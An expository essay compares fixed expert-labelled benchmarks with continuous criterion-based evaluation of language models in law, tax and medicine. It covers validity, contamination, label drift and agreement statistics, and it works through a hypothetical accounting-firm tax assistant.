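# Fixed expert-labelled tests and continuous criterion-based evaluation of language models in professional use

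## The two approaches and what separates them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to write text in reply to text. Professionals mostly use these models to look things up, summarise and draft. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. Four in ten said that their organisation uses generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Among those who already use it, 80% in the legal field use it for legal research, while in tax and accounting 69% use it for tax research and 53% to prepare returns. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants in hospitals' patient-record systems that answer a clinician's questions about a particular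 patient.

An organisation that relies on such answers needs to know how often they are right, and to check again whenever something changes. It can test its system on a gold-standard set, which is a fixed collection of items with answers or labels that experts have supplied and everyone afterwards treats as true. The organisation then counts how many items the system gets right. It can also use continuous evaluation, which means writing down what a good output has to do and grading new outputs against that list for as long as the system is in use.

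Each approach combines a decision about the test items with a decision about the scoring. People tend to discuss the two approaches as rivals, and much of their disagreement is easier to follow when these decisions are considered separately.

### Scoring against a reference answer

The expert's answer to a test item is called the reference answer. The simplest way to use reference answers is in a multiple-choice test such as MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this collection of medical board-exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. One item describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. His urine contains white blood cells but the culture is negative, and he recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad. The item offers four possible causes, and the reference answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*.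 A model gets a point for choosing that option and nothing for choosing another, so nobody needs to read its reasoning. Its score is the share of items it answers correctly.

Professional questions are rarely multiple-choice, and free-text answers are harder to compare with a reference answer. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives the example of a request to summarise the Apollo 11 mission, with one "golden" reference summary. One candidate answer says the astronauts landed on Mars but otherwise reuses the wording of the reference. Another is entirely correct but uses different words, such as "moon rocks" instead of "lunar samples". ROUGE, a family of measures that count shared words and phrases, would score the Mars answer higher.

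Rudd and colleagues recommend several well-written reference answers per question, so that a correct answer has more chances to match. A more thorough remedy is to compare facts instead of wording. Cahoon and colleagues break each reference answer into separate facts and measure what share of them the model's answer contains. An answer with four of five reference facts gets 0.8.

### Scoring against criteria

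A criterion is a written statement that a grader can judge met or not met in a given output. A rubric is a set of weighted criteria used to score one output or one kind of output. The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, their survey of the field, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic judgment gives the whole output a single mark, an analytic rubric gives separate marks for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions. Only the atomic rubric is built from criteria as defined here.

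HealthBench, which OpenAI researchers developed with physicians, scores replies in health conversations this way. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open reimplementation of the test, the worked case is a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She fears needles and low blood sugar and asks what she should know. The rubric has six criteria:

| What the grader looks for in the reply | Points |
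|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Tells her how to monitor her safety | +7 |
| Responds to the fear of needles | +6 |
| Sends her to a clinician about doses | +4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Explains in needlessly technical terms | −2 |

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, divided by the 22 positive points available. The sample reply in the guide meets the four positive criteria and neither of the negative ones, so it scores 22/22, or 1. A reply that did not mention the needles would score 16/22, about 0.73. If it also made up a clinical detail, it would score 8/22, about 0.36.

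A grader makes these judgments. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build AI products, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it rejects valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. People are slow and expensive, but experts set the standard. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM grader, can read free text in bulk, but its verdicts need checking against those of experts. The experts can measure the share of truly good outputs it labels correctly (its sensitivity) and the share of truly bad outputs it labels correctly (its specificity).

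The choice of grader is separate from the choice between references and criteria. HealthBench uses an LLM grader to apply criteria, and Cahoon and colleagues use one to compare answers with a reference.

### Two choices, four combinations

In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) criticise the items and the scoring of earlier medical tests separately. They say that a fixed set of items falls behind clinical guidelines, and that its questions end up in the text on which developers train models, a problem known as contamination. On scoring, they say that word-counting measures cannot show whether an answer is clinically correct and that multiple choice looks little like clinical work.

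Repairing one of these leaves the other where it was. If physicians wrote a careful rubric for every MedQA question, a model could still have memorised the questions. If a hospital wrote new questions every week but went on counting shared words, it would go on marking down correct paraphrases. Medicine happens to supply a real test for each combination:

| | Compared with a reference answer | Judged against criteria |
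|---|---|---|
| **Fixed items** | MedQA: board-exam questions, each with one keyed option | HealthBench: 5,000 health conversations, each with its own weighted criteria |
| **Refreshed items** | BRIE: questions about hospital patients' records, which its makers can regenerate from newer admissions; the score is the share of reference facts in the answer | LiveMedBench: cases that a pipeline collects weekly from online medical communities, each with its own weighted criteria |

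Cahoon and colleagues built the BRIE test. They have regenerated it in full once, using admissions from two years after the first batch, so tests described as "refreshed" may be updated at quite different intervals.

Expert labels and criteria are less sharply separated than fixed and continuous evaluation. In LiveMedBench, a model turns a physician's reply into criteria, so every rubric is based on an expert's answer, and BRIE's list of reference facts works much like a checklist. Criteria add the ability to name a particular error, such as recommending antibiotics for a viral infection, and set a penalty for it. They can also be general enough to fit a question that no expert has answered yet, though the criteria in HealthBench and LiveMedBench are mostly specific to one case, and each new case needs its own.

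There is some evidence that test designers treat the two choices separately in practice. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update a test for language models, and compared the first eight months of 2024 with the same months of 2026:

| Share of papers whose test uses | January–August 2024 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |
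| Scoring by reference answer or automatic metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Scoring by an LLM grader | 25.8% | 40.3% |

So scoring changed a lot, while nearly everyone kept using a fixed collection. The figures don't match the four cells exactly, though. Wang's category of fixed collections probably includes many refreshed tests, since each release is a fixed collection, and an LLM grader may be working from a reference answer. A paper can also have several labels. A language model assigned the labels, and Wang manually checked whether papers belonged in the sample, but not whether the design labels were right. If 5% of the labels in each period were wrong, there would still be a rise in LLM grading, but the small dip in fixed collections might be due to those errors.

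### Grading live traffic

When a test is refreshed, someone still chooses the new items, or builds and checks the process that chooses them, and then runs the system on them away from its users. A grader of live traffic instead assesses the answers that real users received to their own questions.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue for that step in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They write that the controlled settings of tests before release cannot account for the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. They conclude that organisations need measurement after deployment to complement testing before it. Anthropic's guide similarly states that monitoring catches problems that artificial tests miss, but adds that it does so only after the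 problems have reached users, and that live outputs come with no correct answer to grade them by.

That missing answer probably explains why people often treat the two choices as one. An expert can write a reference answer for a fixed item in advance. For a live question, an expert can write one only afterwards, which takes expert time for every question graded. Otherwise the grader has to work from criteria broad enough for questions nobody foresaw, such as whether the answer cites a rule that is in force. The insulin rubric above would not help with the next patient's question about blood pressure. It is therefore more convenient to grade live questions against criteria and fixed items against reference answers, but neither pairing is necessary, and the table includes designs that do the opposite.

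### What can change: an invented tax assistant

For example, a hypothetical accounting firm uses a language-model assistant to answer 12,000 tax questions a month. The firm's specialists have written a gold-standard set of 400 questions with reference answers, about as many questions as the assistant receives in a day. Of the 400, 120 are time-sensitive items, meaning that the correct answer can change when the law or the official figures change. The other 280 cover things that rarely change, such as the difference between a deduction and a credit.

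The model can change, sometimes without the firm having a say. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named rapid releases from vendors as an obstacle to monitoring. When Inspect Evals repeated part of HealthBench in February 2026, it had to use a later version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because the one in the original paper was no longer current.

The product around the model can also change, including its instructions, the documents it searches and how it searches them. These changes can matter as much as a new model. Cahoon and colleagues first gave a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the most recent notes in a patient's record, and then had a search tool pick out passages close in meaning to the question. With the same model, the share of reference facts in the answers rose by 0.18. Fixed sets are best at comparing versions, so the accounting firm's test still works after either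 kind of change. The firm can put the same 400 questions to the old and new versions and compare the results.

Changes in professional rules damage the test. Suppose one of the 120 time-sensitive items, written in the spring of 2025, asks for that year's standard deduction for a single filer, the flat amount that a taxpayer may subtract from income. The correct answer was then $15,000, which the IRS had set in its yearly inflation adjustment (Kiplinger, *2025 Standard Deduction Changes Under New Trump Tax Bill*). On July 4, 2025, a new law raised the deduction for that tax year to $15,750 (IRS, *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*). Anyone grading with the old reference answer would then reject the correct figure and accept the outdated one. If the law changed 20 of the 120 answers, a faultless assistant would score 95% on the full set, while one whose only fault was missing the law would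 score 100%.

The questions clients ask can change while every label stays correct. The same law created an extra deduction of up to $6,000 for people aged 65 and over, according to the IRS's *Taxpayers could see a change in their 2025 tax bill or refund* (2026), and clients will ask about it. A test set from the spring of 2025 has no item on this deduction, so the firm can learn how the assistant handles it only by adding new items, not by correcting outdated answers.

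What users count as good can also change. Something similar happened with Anthropic's coding assistant. The team first wrote tests for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and later added tests for over-engineering, meaning code more elaborate than the task needs. At the accounting firm, staff might at first want a full explanation with every answer, and a year later want two lines and a citation. Even if the law and the questions stayed the same, the firm would have to rewrite its criteria, because new test items scored in the old way would miss the change.

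## Deciding what a score must support: the case against fixed tests and the case for them

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant answers 92% of its 400 test questions correctly. The partners could use that score to choose between two vendors, to decide whether staff may start using a new version, to check whether the assistant has got worse since the spring, or to show a regulator that they supervise it. The score might be good evidence for one of these purposes and poor evidence for another, so the firm has to say what the score is for before it can judge the test.

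### A test is valid for a use

This way of thinking comes from educational and psychological testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. Validity in this sense is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score for a stated use. Because a score's meaning may differ between people or settings, Messick called validation "a continuing process".

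He named two ways a score can mislead. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. It can also measure something irrelevant, as when weak readers do badly on a test of subject knowledge because the questions are hard to read. Irrelevant factors can raise scores too. A reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage, and a language model whose training data included the test questions has much the same advantage.

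Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned the idea into a working method. The evaluator writes down every step from the test answers to the decision, notes what each step assumes, and looks for evidence on each assumption. For approving the tax assistant, the steps might be:

1. The grader marked the answers correctly, so the assistant really got 368 of the 400 right.
2. The 400 questions are a fair sample of questions of this kind, so it would do about as well on others like them.
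3. Clients ask similar questions, so it will do about as well for clients.
4. An error rate of 8% is acceptable given what errors cost and who checks the answers, so staff may use it.

If one step fails, the conclusion loses its support, however strong the other steps are. The firm has less to establish when it is choosing between two vendors. It needs to know only that the assistant with the better test score would also be better in use, not either assistant's true error rate.

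In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Gregory Cizek objects that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. The tax example partly supports him. The first three steps concern what 92% means, while the fourth depends on the consequences of a mistake, which further testing of the assistant will not reveal. But the firm needs support for all four steps before it acts, whether or not "validity" covers them all.

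A test of one property is easily mistaken for a test of another. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a task, the relevance of the documents a system finds, whether its citations support its claims, and whether professionals can use it. LegalBench-RAG, one of the tests the survey covers, measures whether a system finds the right passages in legal documents, not the quality of the answer it then writes. A high score is a good reason to choose that system's search component, but it is very little evidence that the system's memos can be trusted.

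### The argument against fixed tests

Critics give many reasons for distrusting fixed tests, and most of them fit into one argument:

1. A score on a fixed test supports a claim about how well a system does its work today only if five conditions hold:
   - the labels are still right;
   - the items still resemble the work;
   - the model has not seen the answers;
   - the test still separates better systems from worse ones;
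   - "good" still means what it meant when the experts wrote the labels.
2. Each condition can lapse while the test stays exactly the same.
3. A lapse need not show in the score.
4. So anyone who uses the score for a claim about today has to keep checking the conditions with evidence from outside the test.

Premise 1 is a conceptual claim about what we rely on when we infer performance at work from a test score. It is slightly too strong, because the fourth condition matters mainly for comparisons. If two assistants both score 99%, the test cannot help a firm choose between them. It still shows that both can handle those items, and a fall to 90% after an update would be a warning.

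Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, though a single case is enough to show that the conditions can lapse, such as the tax assistant that scored 100% for missing a change in the law. The evidence is uneven on how often and how fast the conditions lapse for a particular test, which is what matters in practice.

Labels go out of date when laws and guidelines change. Contamination is also a concern, because exams for people rely on nobody having seen the questions beforehand. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports three experiments on contamination and concludes that scores reflect a mixture of memorised questions and answer options, real generalisation, and reliance on surface wording. A firm's private test set is less exposed than a public one such as MedQA, but the people and companies who handle it could still leak it.

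A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty tests were saturated, older tests more often than newer ones.

Many tests never resembled the work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model tests from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. They illustrate the danger of reusing such data with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

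The meaning of "good" is the least settled of the five conditions. Among the tests in the review that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and evaluators' own criteria can drift as they read outputs. Evidence can also only partly settle the question. A survey can show whether the accounting firm's staff now prefer two-line answers, but someone still has to decide whether the firm should provide them.

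Fixed tests therefore need upkeep. Some critics go further and argue that organisations should replace them with continuous evaluation, which follows only if continuous evaluation meets the same conditions better. It probably meets two of them better, since live questions are the work itself and a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But a criterion that uses last year's deduction is as wrong as a label that does, and criteria that every output meets do not distinguish between systems either.

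### How well scores predict practice

If the conditions often fail, test scores should be poor guides to practice. The most ambitious attempt to show this in medicine is *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review by Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025). They searched four databases up to August 2025, screened 3,917 records and identified 39 medical tests. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge (mostly exam questions), 15 as tests of practice (such as carrying out tasks in patients' records) and 3 as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues put the gap at 39 to 45 percentage points and call exam-based tests "misleading proxies for clinical competence".

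The scores don't support a gap of that size. Getting 39 and 45 requires subtracting the lowest practice score, 45%, from both ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score gives 15 to 21. The review's table of individual tests also includes knowledge scores below that range: 78.6% on MedQA, 72.4% on an Indian exam collection and 69.2% on a Spanish one. The Spanish score is slightly below one model's 69.67% on MedAgentBench, a practice test.

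The scores also come from different models and different scoring methods. HealthBench's 60%, for example, is a share of rubric points, not of correct answers. The lowest practice score comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals, on which the best model got 45.82% and practising physicians averaged 20%, so the low score is not evidence that the model performs worse than a doctor. Gong and colleagues rate their certainty in comparisons between tests as low, which is hard to reconcile with how firmly they state their conclusions.

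A more basic problem with using the review against fixed tests is that it compares exam questions with practice tests, and HealthBench and most of the other practice tests are fixed too. Whatever its size, the gap is evidence that exam questions are a poor substitute for clinical tasks. That is a reason to choose different items, but it has no bearing on whether to keep them fixed.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closer to practice by running a randomised study of people using the models. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using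 them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

The researchers then scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among users. The transcripts suggest two reasons for this gap. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and users often did not adopt the model's correct suggestions.

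This is strong evidence that exam scores do not establish how well a system will perform with users. However, the study tested three models that are now old, and its participants were members of the public, who probably describe a case less fully than a clinician would. Making tests interactive by using simulated users may not solve the problem, because when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users, the results only weakly predicted those of real people.

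Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collect 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. This evidence is weaker than it first looks. They chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection cannot show how common it is, and one of the systems, a sepsis alert that missed 67% of sepsis cases, was not a language model.

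Bean and colleagues' review of 445 tests found that 53.4% offered some evidence of validity and that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where a test offers no evidence of validity, it is unknown whether its scores mean what its designers say. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that correcting a test's labels does not show that its scores track anything outside the test, and that researchers have done little to study that relationship. There is little evidence either way on how well a carefully built fixed test, with items taken from an organisation's own work, predicts performance in that work.

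### The case for fixed tests

Even Gong and colleagues begin by acknowledging that fixed tests allow standardised, reproducible comparisons between models and over time, at low cost and in a form that regulators can use. Reproducibility matters because an outsider can run the same items to check a vendor's figure. If a vendor reports only on last month's live traffic, which nobody else may see, outsiders have to take its figure on trust.

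The advantage is largest in regression checks, which rerun the same items after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. Suppose the old version of the tax assistant answered 352 of the 400 questions correctly and the new one answers 340, a fall from 88% to 85%. If the firm had tested each version on a different random set of 400 questions, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the two versions were equally good.

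If both versions answer the same 400 questions, the firm can focus on the ones where their results differ. Suppose the new version fails 18 questions that the old one got right, and gets 6 right that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The firm can also read the 18 new failures.

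Defenders of fixed tests for comparing vendors can cite Zhu's analysis of a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu compared twelve tests using the 96 configurations (each one model at one effort setting) that had scores on all of them. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the tests stand in for paid professional work, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. A buyer who relied on the wrong one of these tests would therefore often get a similar ranking.

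Much of this agreement comes from newer models beating older ones, since a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor behind the scores. That doesn't help a buyer choose among models released at about the same time. Correlations between tests also don't show that any of the tests predicts performance at work. In medicine, even the agreement between tests can break down. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, found that models ranked very differently on MedQA and HealthBench.

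Fixing a test in advance also guards against bias, because a team that writes its criteria after reading the outputs may unintentionally favour those its system happens to meet. Zhu, for example, decided before the analysis that adjusting for release date had to lower the general factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The result was 14.9, and Zhu reported the test as failed. The drawback of fixing a standard in advance is that a bad one also stays in force until someone openly replaces it.

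Tests with known answers are better at ruling systems out than at clearing them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of CVs in which one candidate had every relevant qualification the other had and more, so the right choice was known without an expert label. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. The researchers warn that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for valid hiring decisions. A screener that often fails on pairs this clear is unfit for harder choices, but one that passes may still handle harder choices badly. Auditors can also build new pairs from current job adverts, so a test with known answers does not have to reuse old items.

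The last argument for fixed tests is cost. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, cite a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models. Only 61% evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias, and rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did so less often. For a hospital that does no local testing, a published score on a shared test may be the only independent evidence it has. Rather than rely on shared tests, Bielick and colleagues want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing and public bodies to support it. They also question whether a hospital that cannot evaluate a system safely should be using it. That seems right as policy, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose a product this year.

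### Drift in general-purpose models

Part of the case for continual checking comes from experience with older medical software. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four machine-learning models over 2.5 years and 1.83 million records. The models' performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, as patients' characteristics shifted. The usual explanation is that developers fit such a model to one task in one population, such as predicting sepsis at one hospital, so its predictions get worse as new patients differ more from those in the training data.

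Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this reasoning does not apply to language models. Developers do not fit a general-purpose model to a particular hospital's patients. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data, yet it does many of them well. A change in the patients is therefore not in itself a reason to expect its performance to decline.

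They are right about that inference, so a hospital cannot use the 2.5-year study to predict whether a language-model assistant will get worse, or how fast. But the argument against fixed tests does not depend on the study. A new law makes a label wrong no matter how developers trained the model. Kellogg and colleagues also accept that a model's knowledge goes out of date and that it may behave differently across populations in hard-to-predict ways.

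That second concession alone means that performance can fall when users change. Suppose the tax assistant consistently answers 95% of routine questions and 70% of questions about a new law correctly. If questions about the new law rise from 10% to 30% of the total, its overall accuracy drops from 92.5% to 87.5%. Clients get more wrong answers even though the model is no worse at either kind of question and nobody overfitted it. A fixed test with the old mix of questions would miss the drop.

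The objection leaves an organisation without an expected rate of decline, so it has less reason to retest purely on a schedule and more reason to retest when the model, the instructions, the rules or the mix of users changes. A hospital can check whether its patients resemble those on whom developers validated a conventional model, but a general-purpose model has no such population, so the hospital has to test locally from the start.

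Kellogg and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements, so it remains open whether language models hold up better over the years than the older kind of model. They propose monitoring abilities such as summarising across many tasks at once, but would still use fixed material. They suggest supplementing the monitoring with existing benchmarks, and storing example inputs for every workflow so that staff can confirm that a repair has worked.

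### The evidence each decision needs

An organisation may also want to claim that a system helps people, which requires evidence that test scores can't provide. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities with 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without a language-model assistant. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The assistant appeared safe, but the trial did not show that it improved outcomes.

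| Decision | What the organisation needs to know | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Which candidate will do better at this work | The same items for every candidate, taken from the organisation's own work, hard enough to separate them and unlikely to be in their training data |
| Approving a release | Whether errors in use will stay within a limit set beforehand | Current labels, items that match current questions, and a trial with the people who will use the system |
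| Detecting decline | Whether answers have got worse, and whether the system or its surroundings changed | The same items rerun after every change to the system, plus graded samples of recent live answers |
| Reporting to a regulator | Whether an outsider can confirm the claim | A dated test and scoring procedure that an auditor can rerun, a record of when experts last checked the labels, and whatever breakdowns the rules require, such as results by demographic group |
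| Claiming a benefit | Whether people do better with the system than without it | A comparison with a control group, measured by outcomes such as treatment failure |

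## Building a fixed expert-labelled test and noticing when it has expired

Most of these decisions call for a test made from the organisation's own work, with labels that stay correct. Suppose the accounting firm had to build its set of 400 tax questions from scratch.

### Sampling and labelling

The firm starts with a few months of logged staff queries, removes clients' details, sorts the queries by topic and draws at random within each topic. It can draw extra questions on topics that are rare but costly to get wrong, such as penalties for late filing, as long as it weights each topic by its share of the logged queries when it calculates the overall score.

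Logged queries usually need editing before they can serve as test items. For example, nobody can answer "Can she deduct this?" from the log without seeing the invoice. MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating medical risk scores from patients' notes, has the same problem. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had AI agents recompute its 1,047 test answers, and for 66 items the agents concluded that the notes did not support any answer. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such items but relabelling them "not available", so that a model gets credit for declining to answer. A tax assistant should sometimes decline too, so the firm might keep a few unanswerable questions.

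Two specialists then answer every question without seeing each other's answers or the assistant's. Not every published test is labelled this way. A single expert did all the clinical checking for the 160 questions in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which lists this among its limitations. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test based on the records of obstetric and gynaecological patients, three resident doctors checked 100 items, but they saw the existing reference answer beside each question. They judged 96 of the answers correct, 3 uncertain and 1 wrong. People who have just read a plausible answer are inclined to accept it, so the true number of errors may be higher.

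### Measuring agreement

Each specialist also marks whether the correct answer to a question could change with the law. With only two options, they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each had handed out the same number of labels of each kind at random. Suppose the specialists' marks come out like this:

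| | Second specialist: time-sensitive | Second specialist: stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First specialist: time-sensitive** | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| **First specialist: stable** | 12 | 264 | 276 |
| **Total** | 116 | 284 | 400 |

The two specialists agreed on 368 of the 400 items, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. The first called 31% of the items time-sensitive and the second 29%. If they had labelled independently at these rates, both would have chosen "time-sensitive" for 0.31 × 0.29, or about 9% of items, and "stable" for 0.69 × 0.71, or about 49%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore about 0.58, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.81. The specialists achieved about four-fifths of the agreement possible beyond chance, which most researchers would call strong.

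Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels fall into one category. Suppose two reviewers check 100 reference answers and each rejects two, but never the same ones. They agree on 96, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who each accept 98% of answers would agree about that often by chance. *ObGynLongBench* reports a related statistic, Gwet's AC1, for this reason. In this example, AC1 would be about 0.96.

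The firm can simply count how often the specialists agree on the tax answers themselves, since two people rarely arrive at the same dollar amount by luck. High agreement doesn't make the answers right, however, because two specialists who both rely on last year's handbook can give the same outdated answer.

### Settling disagreements, dating labels and keeping items private

A third specialist settles the disagreements after reading both colleagues' reasons. If the third specialist marks 16 of the 32 disputed items as time-sensitive, the set ends up with 120 time-sensitive items and 280 stable ones. When specialists still disagree about an answer after discussing it, the question probably has more than one defensible answer, and the firm should either accept both or drop the item.

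Every label needs a record of its source, the date from which its answer applies and the date it was last checked. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes one way to check such records, using a test of cancer-treatment decisions. Two oncologists, unable to see each other's responses, re-examined 80 reference answers. They judged whether each was clinically correct and whether they could find it at the right place in the guideline. A label with a traceable source is much easier to recheck, because when a guideline changes, the organisation can look up which labels depend on it.

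The record should also keep superseded answers and list the version of the key used for each published score, so that readers can decide how much to trust the scores. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of 400 questions about hospital records, has a version history of this kind. A language model wrote the first reference answers, and no physician reviewed them. All the reported scores use the second version, which has 54 corrections, although the accompanying file documents only 53. A version with full physician validation was still only planned.

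The test items should stay private. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends protecting published tests with passwords and canary strings. A canary string is distinctive text that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and keep them out of training data.

Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes this complaint about the internal tests that AI companies now cite when they launch models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that items and models' responses to them should normally be public, though it accepts restricted access or a delay before release. For a firm that uses its test only for its own decisions, I expect the benefits of secrecy to outweigh this drawback,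 but the firm can still let an auditor read the items and can publish those it retires.

### What a score on 400 items can show

Another 400 questions drawn in the same way would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of items. For a score of 92% on 400 items, it is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% range extends about twice that far on either side of the score, from 89.3% to 94.7%. Halving the range would take 1,600 items. The firm's estimate is least precise for the 120 time-sensitive items, which are the most likely to go wrong. A score of 90% on those items has a 95% range of more than five points on either side.

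Adding items to a test doesn't correct wrong labels. In the earlier example, a change in the law made 20 of the labelled answers wrong, so even a faultless assistant could score only 95%. With the same share of wrong labels, a system that is right 92% of the time would score about 87%, assuming that its mistakes don't match the wrong labels.

MedCalc-Bench, whose original labels came partly from GPT-4, shows how much labels can affect scores. Ye and colleagues obtained high-confidence new labels for 887 of its items, and about a third of them differed from the old ones. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels. If the new labels are right, a model that answered every item correctly would have scored about the same. The four models' same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new labels.

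The new labels also came from an AI model, so physicians worked through 50 of the most disputed items, with one physician per item. Their answers matched the new label on 37 items and the old label on 10. This is good evidence that the new labels are better, but 13 mismatches in 50 are too many to treat the new labels as true on the disputed items.

Results on individual items can help an organisation find bad labels. If strong models tend to fail an item that weak ones pass, the label may be wrong or the question ambiguous. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* measures this as the correlation between models' success on one item and their scores on all the others. It used results from 66 models for one test and 72 for another, but an accounting firm will have only a few candidate models to compare. The firm can still have a specialist reread every item that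 its best candidate fails.

### Outdated labels

A test may go out of date within months, even if the specialists labelled every item correctly. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this in five public sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. One of them still gives China as the most populous country, though it is now India.

Jiang and colleagues had a model pick out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers in July 2025, and put the questions to eight models. They then calculated three measures, all as shares of the time-sensitive items:

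- The **Dataset Drift Score** is the share of items whose label differs from the current answer.
- The **Evaluation Misleading Rate** is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the old label marks it wrong.
- The **Temporal Alignment Gap** is the share on which the model matches the current answer, minus the share on which it matches the label. If it is positive, the old labels understate how well the model does.

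The Dataset Drift Score ranged from 24% to 64%. The Evaluation Misleading Rate exceeded 10% in more than half of the model-test pairings and reached 24%. The Temporal Alignment Gap was positive in 70% of pairings.

These figures need some discounting, first because time-sensitive questions made up 2% to 20% of each set, so outdated labels affected roughly 1% to 9% of all questions. Search errors also mostly push the drift score up, since a wrong search result will usually disagree with the label. When people checked 105 of the answers found on the web, about 90% were accurate. The models were also small and date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may answer with more recent facts, in which case more of their correct answers would be marked wrong against old labels.

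The 64% figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is especially doubtful. It implies that only 36% of the time-sensitive labels were still right, yet GPT-4o mini reportedly gave the current answer to 78% of those questions. The model's answer must therefore have been current and the label outdated for at least 42% of them. The reported Evaluation Misleading Rate is only 17%, so the three figures can't all describe the same run.

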